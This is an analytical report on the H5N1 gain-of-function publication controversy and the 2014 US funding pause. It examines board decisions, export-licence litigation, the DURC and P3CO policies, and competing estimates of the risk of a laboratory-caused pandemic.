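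With data like these, the decision depended largely on what each member assumed in the absence of proof. The majority wanted to see both airborne spread and high pathogenicity in a single virus before calling the paper enabling. The minority started from the fact that wild H5N1 is deadly and saw no good reason to think Fouchier's changes had made it mild. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and was not on the board, took the minority's view at the hearing. He said the engineered virus killed ferrets when researchers put it into their windpipes, just as wild H5N1 does.

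This argument did not apply to Kawaoka's paper because of the virus he chose. Keim explained that biologists who want to add a risky property to a microbe prefer to use a weakened strain, and that Kawaoka's hybrid, built largely from a milder flu virus, came closer to that practice. Fouchier had started from H5N1 as it occurs in nature. Both laboratories had met or exceeded the safety requirements, so the board members based their distinction on the experiments rather than on how careful the scientists were.

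As a condition of its approval, the majority also asked Fouchier to clarify several scientific points in his paper and to leave out any additional information that would enable someone to build a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne between mammals. At the meeting, Fouchier had disclosed another mutation, which made the virus transmissible without repeated passaging, or slowly adapting the virus by infecting one ferret after another. CTV News pointed out that the board did not specifically identify this mutation as the information to leave out. But the condition shows that the majority was willing to withhold details, and that it disagreed with the minority about whether this manuscript revealed too much.

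### What had changed since November?

The new data concerned both the risks and the benefits. The authors had clarified what happened to the ferrets, which made Fouchier's virus look less dangerous than it had in his early descriptions. The board also saw unpublished information on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild, and the majority said this made it more useful for surveillance laboratories to know the specific mutations. Outsiders could not check that judgement at the time. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) noted that the board's statement did not elaborate on the new evidence.

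The manuscripts had also changed. According to Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, the researchers had revised them to clarify their results. Amy Patterson, the NIH official to whom the board reported, insisted that the members had not reconsidered their November advice, because they were judging different papers. This is formally correct but explains little, because the majority now agreed to publish the data and methods that the board had wanted to remove in November.

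The classified briefing came from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center. Keim could not reveal its details, but he said it left many members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers was very likely to have "undesirable political consequences". When Senator Joseph Lieberman asked what these were, Keim mentioned international projects to predict and control flu pandemics. He said some of the agreements behind these projects were very fragile, and the intelligence agencies thought secrecy would damage them.

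Of all the evidence, the board was least able to test the claim about how much the papers would help someone who wanted to misuse them. The briefers spoke at the "secret" level and told members that the supporting information had a higher classification. Keim admitted that the board, made up mostly of academic scientists, "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith" and was perhaps a little naive. Yet he thought the briefing had greatly influenced members' decisions. The board had questioned Fouchier about his ferrets for more than two hours, but it had no comparable way to examine the assessment of who might misuse his work.

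Finally, the board had lost its preferred option, partial publication. On paper it could still recommend this, because it had been asked to what extent the results should be published. But Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported that officials had essentially ruled out redaction, leaving the members to choose between full publication and none. One obstacle was American export control law, which applies when someone withholds information for security reasons. CTV News explained that if the journals had redacted the papers, the law would have made it impossible to share the missing data. Foreign health officials, whom the board wanted to have the details, would not have received them.

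Some members said that this affected the outcome. One told reporters that the board would have preferred to stay with redaction but had decided it was not feasible. Another, the geneticist Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". The same article reports a consensus on the board that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed, so the infeasibility of redaction does not fully explain the reversal.

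Nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed, since the members considered them together. Comparing the two papers helps a little. The briefing and the loss of redaction as an option applied to both, but six members supported Kawaoka's paper and rejected Fouchier's, so the difference between the viruses must have decided their votes. The other twelve may have come to think Fouchier's virus less dangerous, or may have thought that suppressing the paper completely was worse than publishing it. Because the vote doesn't distinguish these reasons, it is weak evidence that the board found Fouchier's paper safe. Keim testified that most members had voted for publication while "clearly still troubled" by the research.

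### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, who had voted against Fouchier's paper, thought the meeting was at fault. On 12 April he sent Patterson a six-page letter, which someone leaked to the news departments of *Science* and *Nature*. He wrote that officials had designed the agenda and list of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, but he thought they had been looking for a way out of a difficult situation more than for a careful assessment of risks and benefits.

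*NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports his specific complaints, which were mostly about missing evidence. He said that no disinterested expert had explained whether people with modest skills and resources could now repeat the experiments, and that the specialists who did address this were doing similar research themselves. Nobody who tracked H5N1 in the field had said whether knowing the mutations would help their work, and nobody had presented data on vaccines or antiviral drugs. He called the security briefing "useless" and one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. It had not covered irresponsible researchers who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories, or extremists who might release such a virus among pigs to disrupt farming.

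Osterholm also objected that the board had only postponed the problem. Fouchier's newly disclosed mutation would presumably lead to another paper, and the board would then face the same questions, still without a way to share details selectively.

Patterson replied point by point on 25 April. She said there was "no 'right answer'" towards which officials had tried to steer the board, according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). In CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she added that her staff had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comments from Osterholm. She said that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and WHO had represented surveillance and control, that the board's own members were experts, and that they had discussed at length whether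 the papers would enable misuse. Many had told her they found the security briefing thorough and helpful. Osterholm said he had recommended independent specialists whom nobody invited, but Patterson said NIH had received no such suggestions from him, and the published accounts do not resolve the contradiction.

Keim conceded more, telling the senators that the witness list was biased because the main speakers were the investigators, who wanted to publish in prestigious journals, and a third scientist who collaborated with them. He did not think this had done much harm, since scientists routinely evaluate work by colleagues who have a stake in it. That answer is reasonable for the ferret data, but it does not address evidence that nobody presented. An experienced microbiologist can find a weakness in Fouchier's experiment but may not know how quickly a veterinary laboratory in an affected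 country can sequence a virus.

Inglesby gave the senators some of the information on surveillance that Osterholm had found lacking. He said that few surveillance systems collected genetic data on bird flu, and that they analysed very few sequences in real time. Even if a laboratory found one of the mutations in poultry, officials would cull the flock, as they would have done anyway. Fauci answered that NIH would support little research if it counted only immediate benefits, because useful knowledge accumulates gradually. Inglesby agreed about science in general, but replied that supporters of the H5N1 work had been claiming urgent practical benefits and that he had not seen a compelling case for them.

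Osterholm's evidence does not establish that officials set out to obtain a particular vote. His complaint about the balance of the evidence is much better supported, since the board's chair agreed with part of it and two other dissenters, David Relman and the retired judge Susan Ehrlich, said publicly that the letter raised valid points. The minority got its doubts about surveillance into the board's report, so these arguments were part of the discussion. However, several members told CTV News that NIH had posted the report without letting them approve the final wording.

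Despite the complaint, the health secretary and Francis Collins, the NIH director, accepted the board's advice later in April and told the journals so.

### What could governments actually do?

American officials had few good options once the papers were finished. They could ask for redaction, as they did. Classification was legally possible, but it would have kept the findings from the foreign laboratories that were supposed to benefit. Funders have more influence when they set their terms in advance. Daniel Gerstein of the Department of Homeland Security told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that his department's research contracts typically allow it to object to publication. With such a clause, officials could have done more than request redaction, but they would still have faced the problem of sharing the details abroad.

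Nearly everyone wanted controlled access. The board asked for it in 2011. In March 2012 the board's majority and minority both called it a critical need, and the board warned that further findings unfit for wide release would probably appear "in the very near future". WHO's experts thought controlled access might be useful in later cases. But it required somebody to vet the recipients, run a secure service in many countries and accept the blame for a leak, which is hard to arrange in the few months between a paper's submission and its publication.

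#### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had the legal power to control exports, which the American board lacked, although nobody had designed that power for scientific papers. A 2009 European regulation controls exports that could contribute to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the government decided that sending Fouchier's paper to *Science*, an American journal, counted as an export. The American debate had surprised the government, which saw an export licence as its only option, according to an account published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office.

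Fouchier at first intended to submit the paper without an export licence, CIDRAP News (2012) reported. Doing so could have brought up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

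Erasmus Medical Center, Fouchier's employer, challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 judges in Haarlem ruled for the government. DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reports their reasoning that publication would have contravened European rules on the spread of biological weapons and so required a permit. In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling, holding that Erasmus had no case to bring because it had applied for and received a licence. (UNODA dates this decision to 22 June and Arms Control Law to 15 July.) After three years of argument, the courts had not settled whether a government may require a licence to publish research of this kind.

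A scientist who ignored the licence requirement risked prison, but the requirement was poorly matched to the danger because export law depends on whether something crosses a border. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) complained that nobody knew whether Fouchier could have published in a European journal without permission, even though readers everywhere would have learned the same details.

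#### The researchers' moratorium

Meanwhile, on 20 January 2012, about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would suspend some of their work for 60 days. They would not try to make highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the H5N1 viruses that already spread among ferrets. NIH, the CDC and other American agencies said they would follow the same rule. The participants in the Geneva meeting wanted the pause to last until authorities had settled the safety conditions for such research, and it lasted about a year.

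The moratorium took effect quickly and, unlike the Dutch licence or American funding rules, could cover a laboratory in any country, whoever paid for its work. But the researchers had imposed it on themselves, although Fauci said he had encouraged them to, and they could end it when they chose. It also applied only to future experiments, not to the two papers, whose publication the journals had separately agreed to delay.

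#### The DURC policy of March 2012

On 29 March, the day before the board announced its votes, the US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern. The policy requires agencies to review the research they fund or conduct, including proposals they have not yet funded. An agency checks whether a project involves one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more transmissible. If so, the agency decides whether the project meets the definition of dual-use research of concern. If it does, the agency weighs the risks and benefits and works out a plan with the researchers to reduce the risk.

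Such a plan might change the experiment, tighten the laboratory's precautions or decide in advance how the scientists will report their results. If these measures are not enough, the agency can ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research, or refuse or end its funding. Officials had to report their first counts of projects to the White House within 60 days and their plans within 90.

Fauci gave the senators an early indication of how much research this review would catch. His institute had found no DURC in 404 of its own projects and 147 manuscripts. It found 10 cases (2.6%) among 381 outside grants and contracts, and seven of those cases involved influenza. A review that singles out so few projects is unlikely to burden most scientists, but the figures do not show whether it singled out the right ones. Inglesby asked NIH to publish what had caused concern in the 10 cases and how it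 had reduced the risks, without naming the researchers.

The policy did not apply to research without federal funding, and Gerstein warned that much DURC lay outside direct US government control. The policy's list of agents included highly pathogenic bird flu and the reconstructed 1918 virus but not SARS, which had infected laboratory workers in at least three incidents about nine years earlier. The policy also kept voluntary redaction as an option, although officials had just concluded that they could not make redaction work for the two papers.

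The board said that the new policy had informed its recommendations. The policy may have made publication easier to accept by offering some assurance that reviewers would catch the next such experiment before it was written up. But it could not make Fouchier's existing paper less useful to someone who wanted to misuse it.

The board also noted that no specific guidelines existed for deciding whether scientists should carry out gain-of-function experiments on flu viruses, and it asked the government to provide them. At the Senate hearing, Inglesby suggested deciding in advance whether some experiments should never be done, such as making an airborne H5N1 virus resistant to vaccines. Fauci agreed that some experiments should not take place but preferred to weigh each case. Gerstein opposed fixed prohibitions because he expected people to find ways around them.

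## Why was funding paused in 2014, and how far apart were the risk estimates?

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses until the government had assessed their risks and adopted a new policy. The two H5N1 papers had been in print for more than two years by then. The immediate cause was a series of unrelated accidents at federal laboratories. Over the next few months, critics and defenders of the research tried to calculate the chance that it would start a pandemic, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million.

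### The accidents and the two campaigns

In June 2014 a mistake at the CDC may have exposed as many as 75 of its scientists to anthrax. A few weeks later, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, Food and Drug Administration employees found forgotten vials of smallpox in storage. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned, also describes how the CDC shipped a flu sample without knowing that it was contaminated with the deadlier H5N1 virus.

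None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. The anthrax workers could have used a harmless strain, according to the CDC's own review, as Rozell points out in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*. The accidents therefore gave no evidence about how deadly an airborne H5N1 virus would be or how useful it was to make one. They did show that people in well-regarded laboratories make serious mistakes, and critics of the research had already based their case on that possibility. In May, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) had argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that a moderate programme of such work would put many lives at risk even if accidents were rare. They cited the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical research drawn up after the Second World War, which they read as allowing an experiment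 that endangers life only if its benefits are large enough to offset the risk and cannot be obtained by safer means.

On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists that included Lipsitch, issued a statement that drew on the accidents. ZNetwork's *An accident waiting to happen* quotes its central argument, that accidental infection with any pathogen is worrying but infection with a newly made, highly transmissible virus is much more so. The group wanted researchers to curtail such experiments until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Later that month a rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that research on dangerous pathogens was necessary and could be done safely. It thought that running laboratories well gave better protection than restricting which experiments they could do.

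### What did the pause cover?

The U.S. Government (2014) announced on 17 October that it would release no new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, by the respiratory route. Scientists could still test naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible. The government asked researchers with existing grants or other sources of funding to stop voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

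The pause had no fixed end date. Officials hoped to finish in under a year, with six months for deliberation and three for writing the policy, but HHS did not lift its pause until December 2017.

Officials could pause funding for a project if they foresaw that it would strengthen one of three kinds of virus in some mammal, without having to show that it endangered people. This was close to a rule-out standard, although it applied only to federal money and the government meant it to be temporary. Some prominent scientists agreed that the work could be dangerous and that somebody should assess the risk, but wanted funding to continue meanwhile because a pause would harm laboratories and careers. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, answered that nobody yet had a credible way of judging the risk, so the responsible course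 was to wait for one. People who agreed about the evidence could therefore still disagree about whether to continue funding while evidence was missing.

The definition also covered work that few people had been worried about. Kanta Subbarao, a virologist at NIH's infectious disease institute (NIAID), said the pause had affected efforts to develop a small animal model for MERS, according to GBH's *Scientists fight for superbug research as U.S. pauses funding* (2014). Scientists adapt a virus to mice so they can test drugs on sick animals. A virus that gains the ability to sicken mice has become more harmful to a mammal, so this work could meet the definition even if the virus became no more dangerous to people.

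The pause on existing work was also less voluntary than the published terms suggest. GBH reported that some researchers had received what they called "cease-and-desist" letters from NIH. Yoshihiro Kawaoka told NPR (2014) that he would have to pause further H5N1 transmission studies that the government had already approved. He added, "We will never be able to satisfy critics who call for 'zero risk.'" Kawaoka had reason to complain, because the government had not set a level of risk at which the work could resume, although Lipsitch and Inglesby did not ask for zero risk.

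### How many projects stopped?

The pause affected 18 federally funded projects and contracts, of which 7 later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025). Other figures differ mostly because they count institutions or laboratories. At least 14 institutions held the 18 grants or contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. Klotz (2015) counts 15 laboratories in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*. The Genetic Literacy Project repeated an early press estimate of about two dozen NIH studies and some at the Department of Agriculture.

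The pause was narrow by any of these counts. Lipsitch and Inglesby found more than 250 active NIH projects with influenza, coronavirus, SARS or MERS in their titles, so the 18 projects were at most 7% of them.

Seven exemptions out of 18 is a large share, however, and suggests that the definition covered much work that officials thought too valuable to stop. The published terms allowed exemptions only for urgent need, and the Congressional Research Service does not give the reasons for individual cases. Projects could also resume without an exemption if NIH agreed that they fell outside the definition, and researchers were still negotiating with NIH about this in December 2014.

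The 2016 commentary *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, written as the NSABB was finishing its advice, warned that the longer the pause lasted, the more likely important work was to go undone or move elsewhere. It added that no experiments had been on hold during the almost five years the government took to act on the board's 2007 advice.

### Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation

The method itself was uncontroversial. To estimate the risk of an accidental pandemic, one multiplies three numbers:

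expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads widely × deaths in the pandemic

A laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year. Lipsitch and Inglesby took the first number from accident reports on select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories reported four infections at biosafety level 3 (BSL3), the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. A second estimate comes from NIAID's own BSL3 laboratories, which recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

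For the second number, they cited a simulation in which an infected worker started an uncontrolled outbreak 10% to 20% of the time, but they used the wider range of 5% to 60% from simpler models. Multiplying that range by 0.2% gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% that a laboratory will start a pandemic in a given year, or one expected pandemic for every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years of work.

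The world's population was about 7 billion when Lipsitch and Inglesby made their estimate, and past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of people. They assumed that between 1% and 60% of those infected would die; the higher figure is close to the fatality rate among confirmed H5N1 cases. They put the resulting death toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure appears to be a mistake, because 1% of 24% of 7 billion is about 17 million. Their final estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year is consistent with 17 million. The estimate based on NIAID records was higher still, at 10,000 to over 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker-year.

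Expected deaths are an average, and almost every laboratory-year would pass without a death. Rozell objects that such averages can mislead, since few people would treat a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths and a near-certainty of one death alike, even though the expected toll is the same.

Lipsitch and Inglesby offered their figures as an illustration and listed reasons the figures might be wrong. They might be too high because most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, vaccines and drugs might contain an outbreak, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. They might be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other biosafety levels, and some countries have looser standards than the United States. Rozell recounts that when Lipsitch presented the numbers at a meeting in December 2014, Fouchier said, "I prefer no numbers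 rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense."

### Fouchier's reply

In January 2015, however, Fouchier used the same accident reports in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* to estimate the risk at his own laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center, where ten people had access. The total for everyone with access to select agents was 70,000 person-years, and none of the infections involved a virus, so he put the risk at less than one infection per 70,000 person-years.

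He then reduced this figure to account for the laboratory's precautions. His staff handled the virus inside airtight cabinets, through fitted gloves, and worked in pairs with animals. He assumed that these measures and their training made an infection at least ten times less likely. The staff were also vaccinated against H5N1, which he took to prevent 65% of infections, and anyone exposed would receive an antiviral drug that prevented 80% of the rest. That left less than one infection per 10 million person-years, or one per million years for the whole laboratory.

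Fouchier made similar reductions to the chance of spread. He began with the same 5% to 60%, then assumed that a vaccinated and treated worker would give off perhaps 100 times less virus. Quarantine would cut the number of people the worker met from about 100 to one at most, which he counted as another hundredfold reduction. He halved the result because the viruses had adapted to ferrets and spread less well than ordinary flu. He expected a worker to infect someone else "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years", and called the risk negligible.

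Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 0.2% chance of infection a year and a 5% to 60% chance of spread. The table shows how each choice lowers the estimate for a laboratory like Fouchier's relative to theirs.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections counted | 4, all from BSL3 laboratories | Fewer than 1, because none was viral | 4 times |
| People with access | About 34 in the average laboratory | 10 | 3.4 times |
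| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | No adjustment | Assumed benefit | 10 times |
| Vaccination of staff | No adjustment | 65% effective | 2.9 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80% effective | 5 times |
| Virus given off by an infected worker | No adjustment | Much less after vaccine and drugs | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | One contact instead of 100 | 100 times |
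| Spread among people | As for pandemic flu | Half as efficient | 2 times |
| **Combined** | Once in about 1,000 to 10,000 years | Less than once in 33 billion years | About 40 million times |

The five precautions account for a factor of about 1.4 million, the choice of comparable laboratories for a factor of 14, and doubt about spread among people for a factor of only 2. The assumed number of deaths hardly affects the disagreement. Even if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, Fouchier's highest probability would imply about one expected death per 20 years of work.

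### Which laboratories are comparable?

Fouchier argued that virologists and bacteriologists work differently, so bacterial infections should not be used to estimate the risk at a flu laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) responded in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* that they knew of no evidence that bacteriology laboratories have more accidents. They also objected that he had excluded the bacterial infections but kept the years of bacterial work, which makes the infection rate look lower than it is.

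Fouchier was also wrong to infer from zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years that the true rate is below one in 2,044. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.15% a year (three divided by the number of years observed). That upper limit is almost as high as the 0.2% he was trying to replace, and counting only the years of work with viruses would raise it. The American reports are therefore compatible with both sides' starting points. Outside the United States, high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom have had accidental infections with viruses.

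Fouchier had a better case for adjusting for the number of workers, since ten people have fewer chances to make a mistake than 34. But a person with access may spend every day in the laboratory or hardly enter it, so Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred the NIAID records, which count hours worked.

### How much credit should precautions get?

Fouchier's precautions deserve some credit in a risk assessment, as Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed, but nobody had measured the precautions' effect. Fouchier acknowledged that the true size of the first reduction, which he put at tenfold, was unknown, and his critics called the figure arbitrary.

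The figures for vaccines and drugs came from published studies, but he may have counted their benefit twice. Workers in many of the laboratories behind the 0.2% figure already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so that rate partly reflects their protection. Also, no one can be sure that a vaccine or drug will work against a new virus until someone has made the virus and tested it. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that drugs and vaccination together would reduce the amount of virus an infected worker gives off by a factor of 5 to 8, rather than 100.

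A more serious problem is that Fouchier multiplied the benefits as if each precaution worked independently, when several depend on somebody noticing the accident. A worker who doesn't know she is infected receives no antiviral drug and doesn't go into quarantine. In the simulation that both sides used, an infection had about a 5% to 15% chance of going undetected. If one infection in 20 goes unnoticed and spreads as it would have without precautions, quarantine and treatment can reduce the overall chance of spread by a factor of at most 20, even if they work perfectly in the other 19 cases. Fouchier had reduced it by a factor of 10,000, so this correction alone would raise his estimate about 500-fold, although the risk would still be very small.

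Some accidents bypass the precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that in three recent CDC incidents, staff took dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was safe. Two were the anthrax and H5N1 mistakes, and the third was a mix-up of live and inactivated Ebola samples, which came to light in December 2014, after the pause had begun. Once such material reaches a second laboratory, the first laboratory's cabinets, however good, cannot protect an unvaccinated worker there. As a purely hypothetical example, if a mistake of this kind infected someone once in 100,000 laboratory-years, and 5% of such infections spread, the risk of a pandemic would be one in 2 million per year. That is about 17,000 times Fouchier's highest figure, however good his own laboratory was.

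An estimate as low as his is therefore hard to believe even if every step seems plausible, because the chance that the calculation left something out is far greater than one in 33 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby made this point, citing earlier work on estimating very unlikely catastrophes. But the argument doesn't show that their own estimate is right for Erasmus, since that estimate does not account for precautions that surely reduce the risk somewhat.

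In April 2015, Fouchier accepted three of their criticisms in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (Fouchier, 2015). He agreed that the tenfold reduction needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. The reply did not include a revised estimate.

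That letter was a reply to Klotz, an arms-control analyst. Klotz accepted, for the sake of argument, Fouchier's figure of one infection per laboratory in a million years. If 30 laboratories did such work for ten years, the chance of at least one infection would then be 0.03%. Assuming a 10% chance of spread and 140 million deaths in a pandemic, he calculated 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year, which he thought no ethics board would approve. Fouchier objected that only a little over a handful of laboratories did this work and that Klotz had not justified the 10%. The second objection matters because using Fouchier's highest figure for spread instead reduces the 14 deaths to about 0.004. Even agreement about how often workers become infected would therefore not have settled the dispute.

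### Would the virus spread among people?

Fouchier thought that adaptation to ferrets might make the viruses much less dangerous to people, though his calculation only halved the chance of spread to account for this. Virologists have long weakened viruses by growing them in other hosts, and he gave the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as an example. He also considered a fatality rate near 60% unrealistic but did not propose another.

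Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that viruses do not always become milder when they become airborne, since an H7N1 bird flu virus had become transmissible in ferrets without losing its ability to kill them. They also saw a contradiction in Fouchier's position. He and Kawaoka had justified their experiments as a way to learn which viruses might cause a human pandemic. If the results are a poor guide to what happens in people, the experiments are safer but less useful for that purpose.

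They illustrated this by supposing that a quarter of ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, which would still be very high. But three out of four warnings based on the same mutations would be false, and they argued that this could cancel the benefit to public health or even reverse it. That goes too far, because a warning that is right one time in four can be worth having if acting on it takes few resources.

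Later work partly supports using ferrets to study how flu spreads in humans. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, 2015) compiled 240 estimates of how readily flu spreads in ferrets and humans. Differences between flu subtypes in ferrets explained 66% of the differences in humans. This is some evidence that airborne spread in ferrets is relevant to humans, but a third of the variation remains unexplained, and nobody can check the relationship for a laboratory-made virus that has never infected a person.

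### Do later accident data favour either side?

The two sides disagreed about whether the CDC accidents were evidence. Fouchier saw no reason to change his calculation, because the accidents had not led to any infections. His critics thought they showed how safety procedures fail. The accidents do little to establish the rate of infection, but they count against Fouchier's method, which assumed that the virus stayed in his laboratory and that his staff would notice an exposure.

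Fouchier also wrote that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no known laboratory infections. He left open what had caused the 1977 flu epidemic, which some people attribute to a laboratory accident. The clean record is reassuring but too short to decide between the estimates. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year, 30 laboratories working for ten years would still have a 55% chance of no infections, and fewer laboratories would have a higher chance.

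He added that flu pandemics had arisen naturally about every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. His critics' figures also make a natural pandemic more likely, though by a smaller margin. Ten laboratories, each with a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic, would together cause them at 3% to 30% of the natural rate.

Better records could have narrowed the gap. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish infections by biosafety level, so that researchers could divide the number of BSL3 infections by the years of BSL3 work. But laboratories often fail to report accidents, and Rozell cited a 2015 newspaper investigation which suggested that American records were poorly tracked and hard for the public to obtain. The consultants NIH hired to assess the risks during the pause were asked for the absolute probability of an accident,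 but so much basic data was missing that they could only compare the risks of different experiments.

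## What did the review conclude, and what did the P3CO framework catch?

The NSABB concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and HHS then set up a system to find and examine that part. The board finished its advice in May 2016, about 19 months after the pause began, and HHS took another 19 months to act on it. By the end of 2024, HHS had reviewed four projects under its Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. Officials had already stopped two of them in 2014. People who looked at this record disagreed about whether dangerous projects were rare or the rule for finding them was too vague.

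### How did Gryphon Scientific compare the risks?

During the pause, the NSABB had to advise on the design of a risk-benefit study and then recommend how to judge proposals (NSABB, 2016). NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland policy analysis firm, to do the study for $1.1 million. The firm's report, dated 8 December 2015, was 1,001 pages long, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

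The board wanted the study to cover a wide range of risks, including laboratory accidents, theft of pathogens, misuse of published results, the spread of such experiments to less careful laboratories, harm to farm animals, economic losses and damage to public trust in science. Its list of benefits included scientific knowledge, better surveillance, drugs and vaccines, and better-informed decisions about what to stockpile.

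Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents and partly quantified the biosecurity risk, treating attacks on laboratories separately from misuse of published research. It assessed the benefits only qualitatively. Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, told the board in September 2015 that there was too little data to quantify them. Gryphon therefore could not subtract expected deaths from expected lives saved, even if all its accident figures were right.

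The estimates of accident risk were comparative. The aim was to find the change in risk when a laboratory works with a modified virus instead of the wild one, as Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the NSABB. Missing accident records ruled out absolute probabilities, but a comparison needs less data, because some of the unknown numbers cancel out. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's formula, expected deaths are *p* × *s* × *d*, for the chance of infection, the chance of wide spread and the deaths that follow. If the same staff handle both viruses in the same way, *p* is the same for both:

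risk of modified virus ÷ risk of wild virus = (*s* × *d* for the modified virus) ÷ (*s* × *d* for the wild virus)

Suppose the modified virus is four times more likely to spread than the original but kills half as many people when it does. It is then twice as dangerous to work with, whether workers become infected once in 500 years or once in a million years.

This makes it possible to rank experiments without knowing how often accidents happen. But an official cannot use a ratio alone to decide whether to allow an experiment, because the seriousness of a doubled risk depends on how large the risk was to begin with. Comparing two viruses under the same precautions also could not settle how well the precautions worked, which was the main dispute between Fouchier and his critics.

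The result also depends on the virus chosen for comparison. At a National Academies meeting in February 2016, Casagrande discussed using the 1918 pandemic strain. An airborne H5N1 virus would look much more dangerous beside wild H5N1, which hardly spreads between people, than beside the 1918 virus, which spread around the world. An official could reasonably want to know both how much danger the experiment adds to the wild virus and whether the product is worse than something laboratories already keep, but the two answers can support different decisions about the same experiment.

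Outsiders had little time to check any of this. Klotz (2015), the arms-control analyst who had disputed Fouchier's figures, complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* that he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages. He thought it nearly impossible for anyone to follow the whole analysis in that time, so he commented only on the chapter on accidents. At a two-day meeting in January 2016, the NSABB asked a panel whether Gryphon's assumptions were sound and which risks or benefits the firm had overstated or understated, according to NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016). The discussants included David Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, and Kanta Subbarao, whose institute's MERS work had been disrupted by the pause.

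### Could a risk-benefit study settle the question?

NIH commissioned the ethicist Michael Selgelid of Monash University to write a paper, *Gain-of-Function Research*, to help the board interpret Gryphon's results. He expected a risk-benefit study to improve decisions but doubted that it could settle them. One obstacle was poor data, especially on what malicious people might do. Another was that people can agree on every number and still disagree about how much weight to give a small chance of a catastrophe.

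He illustrated this with a hypothetical choice about H5N1 research. In his example, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people if the research isn't done. The research might lead to better control measures, but it might also cause a pandemic through an accident or deliberate misuse.

| Possible pandemic if the research goes ahead | Chance | Deaths | Chance × deaths |
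|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, no better control measures | 5% | 100 million | 5 million |
| Natural, better control measures | 5% | 40 million | 2 million |
| From research, ordinary strain, no better control | 0.6% | 100 million | 600,000 |
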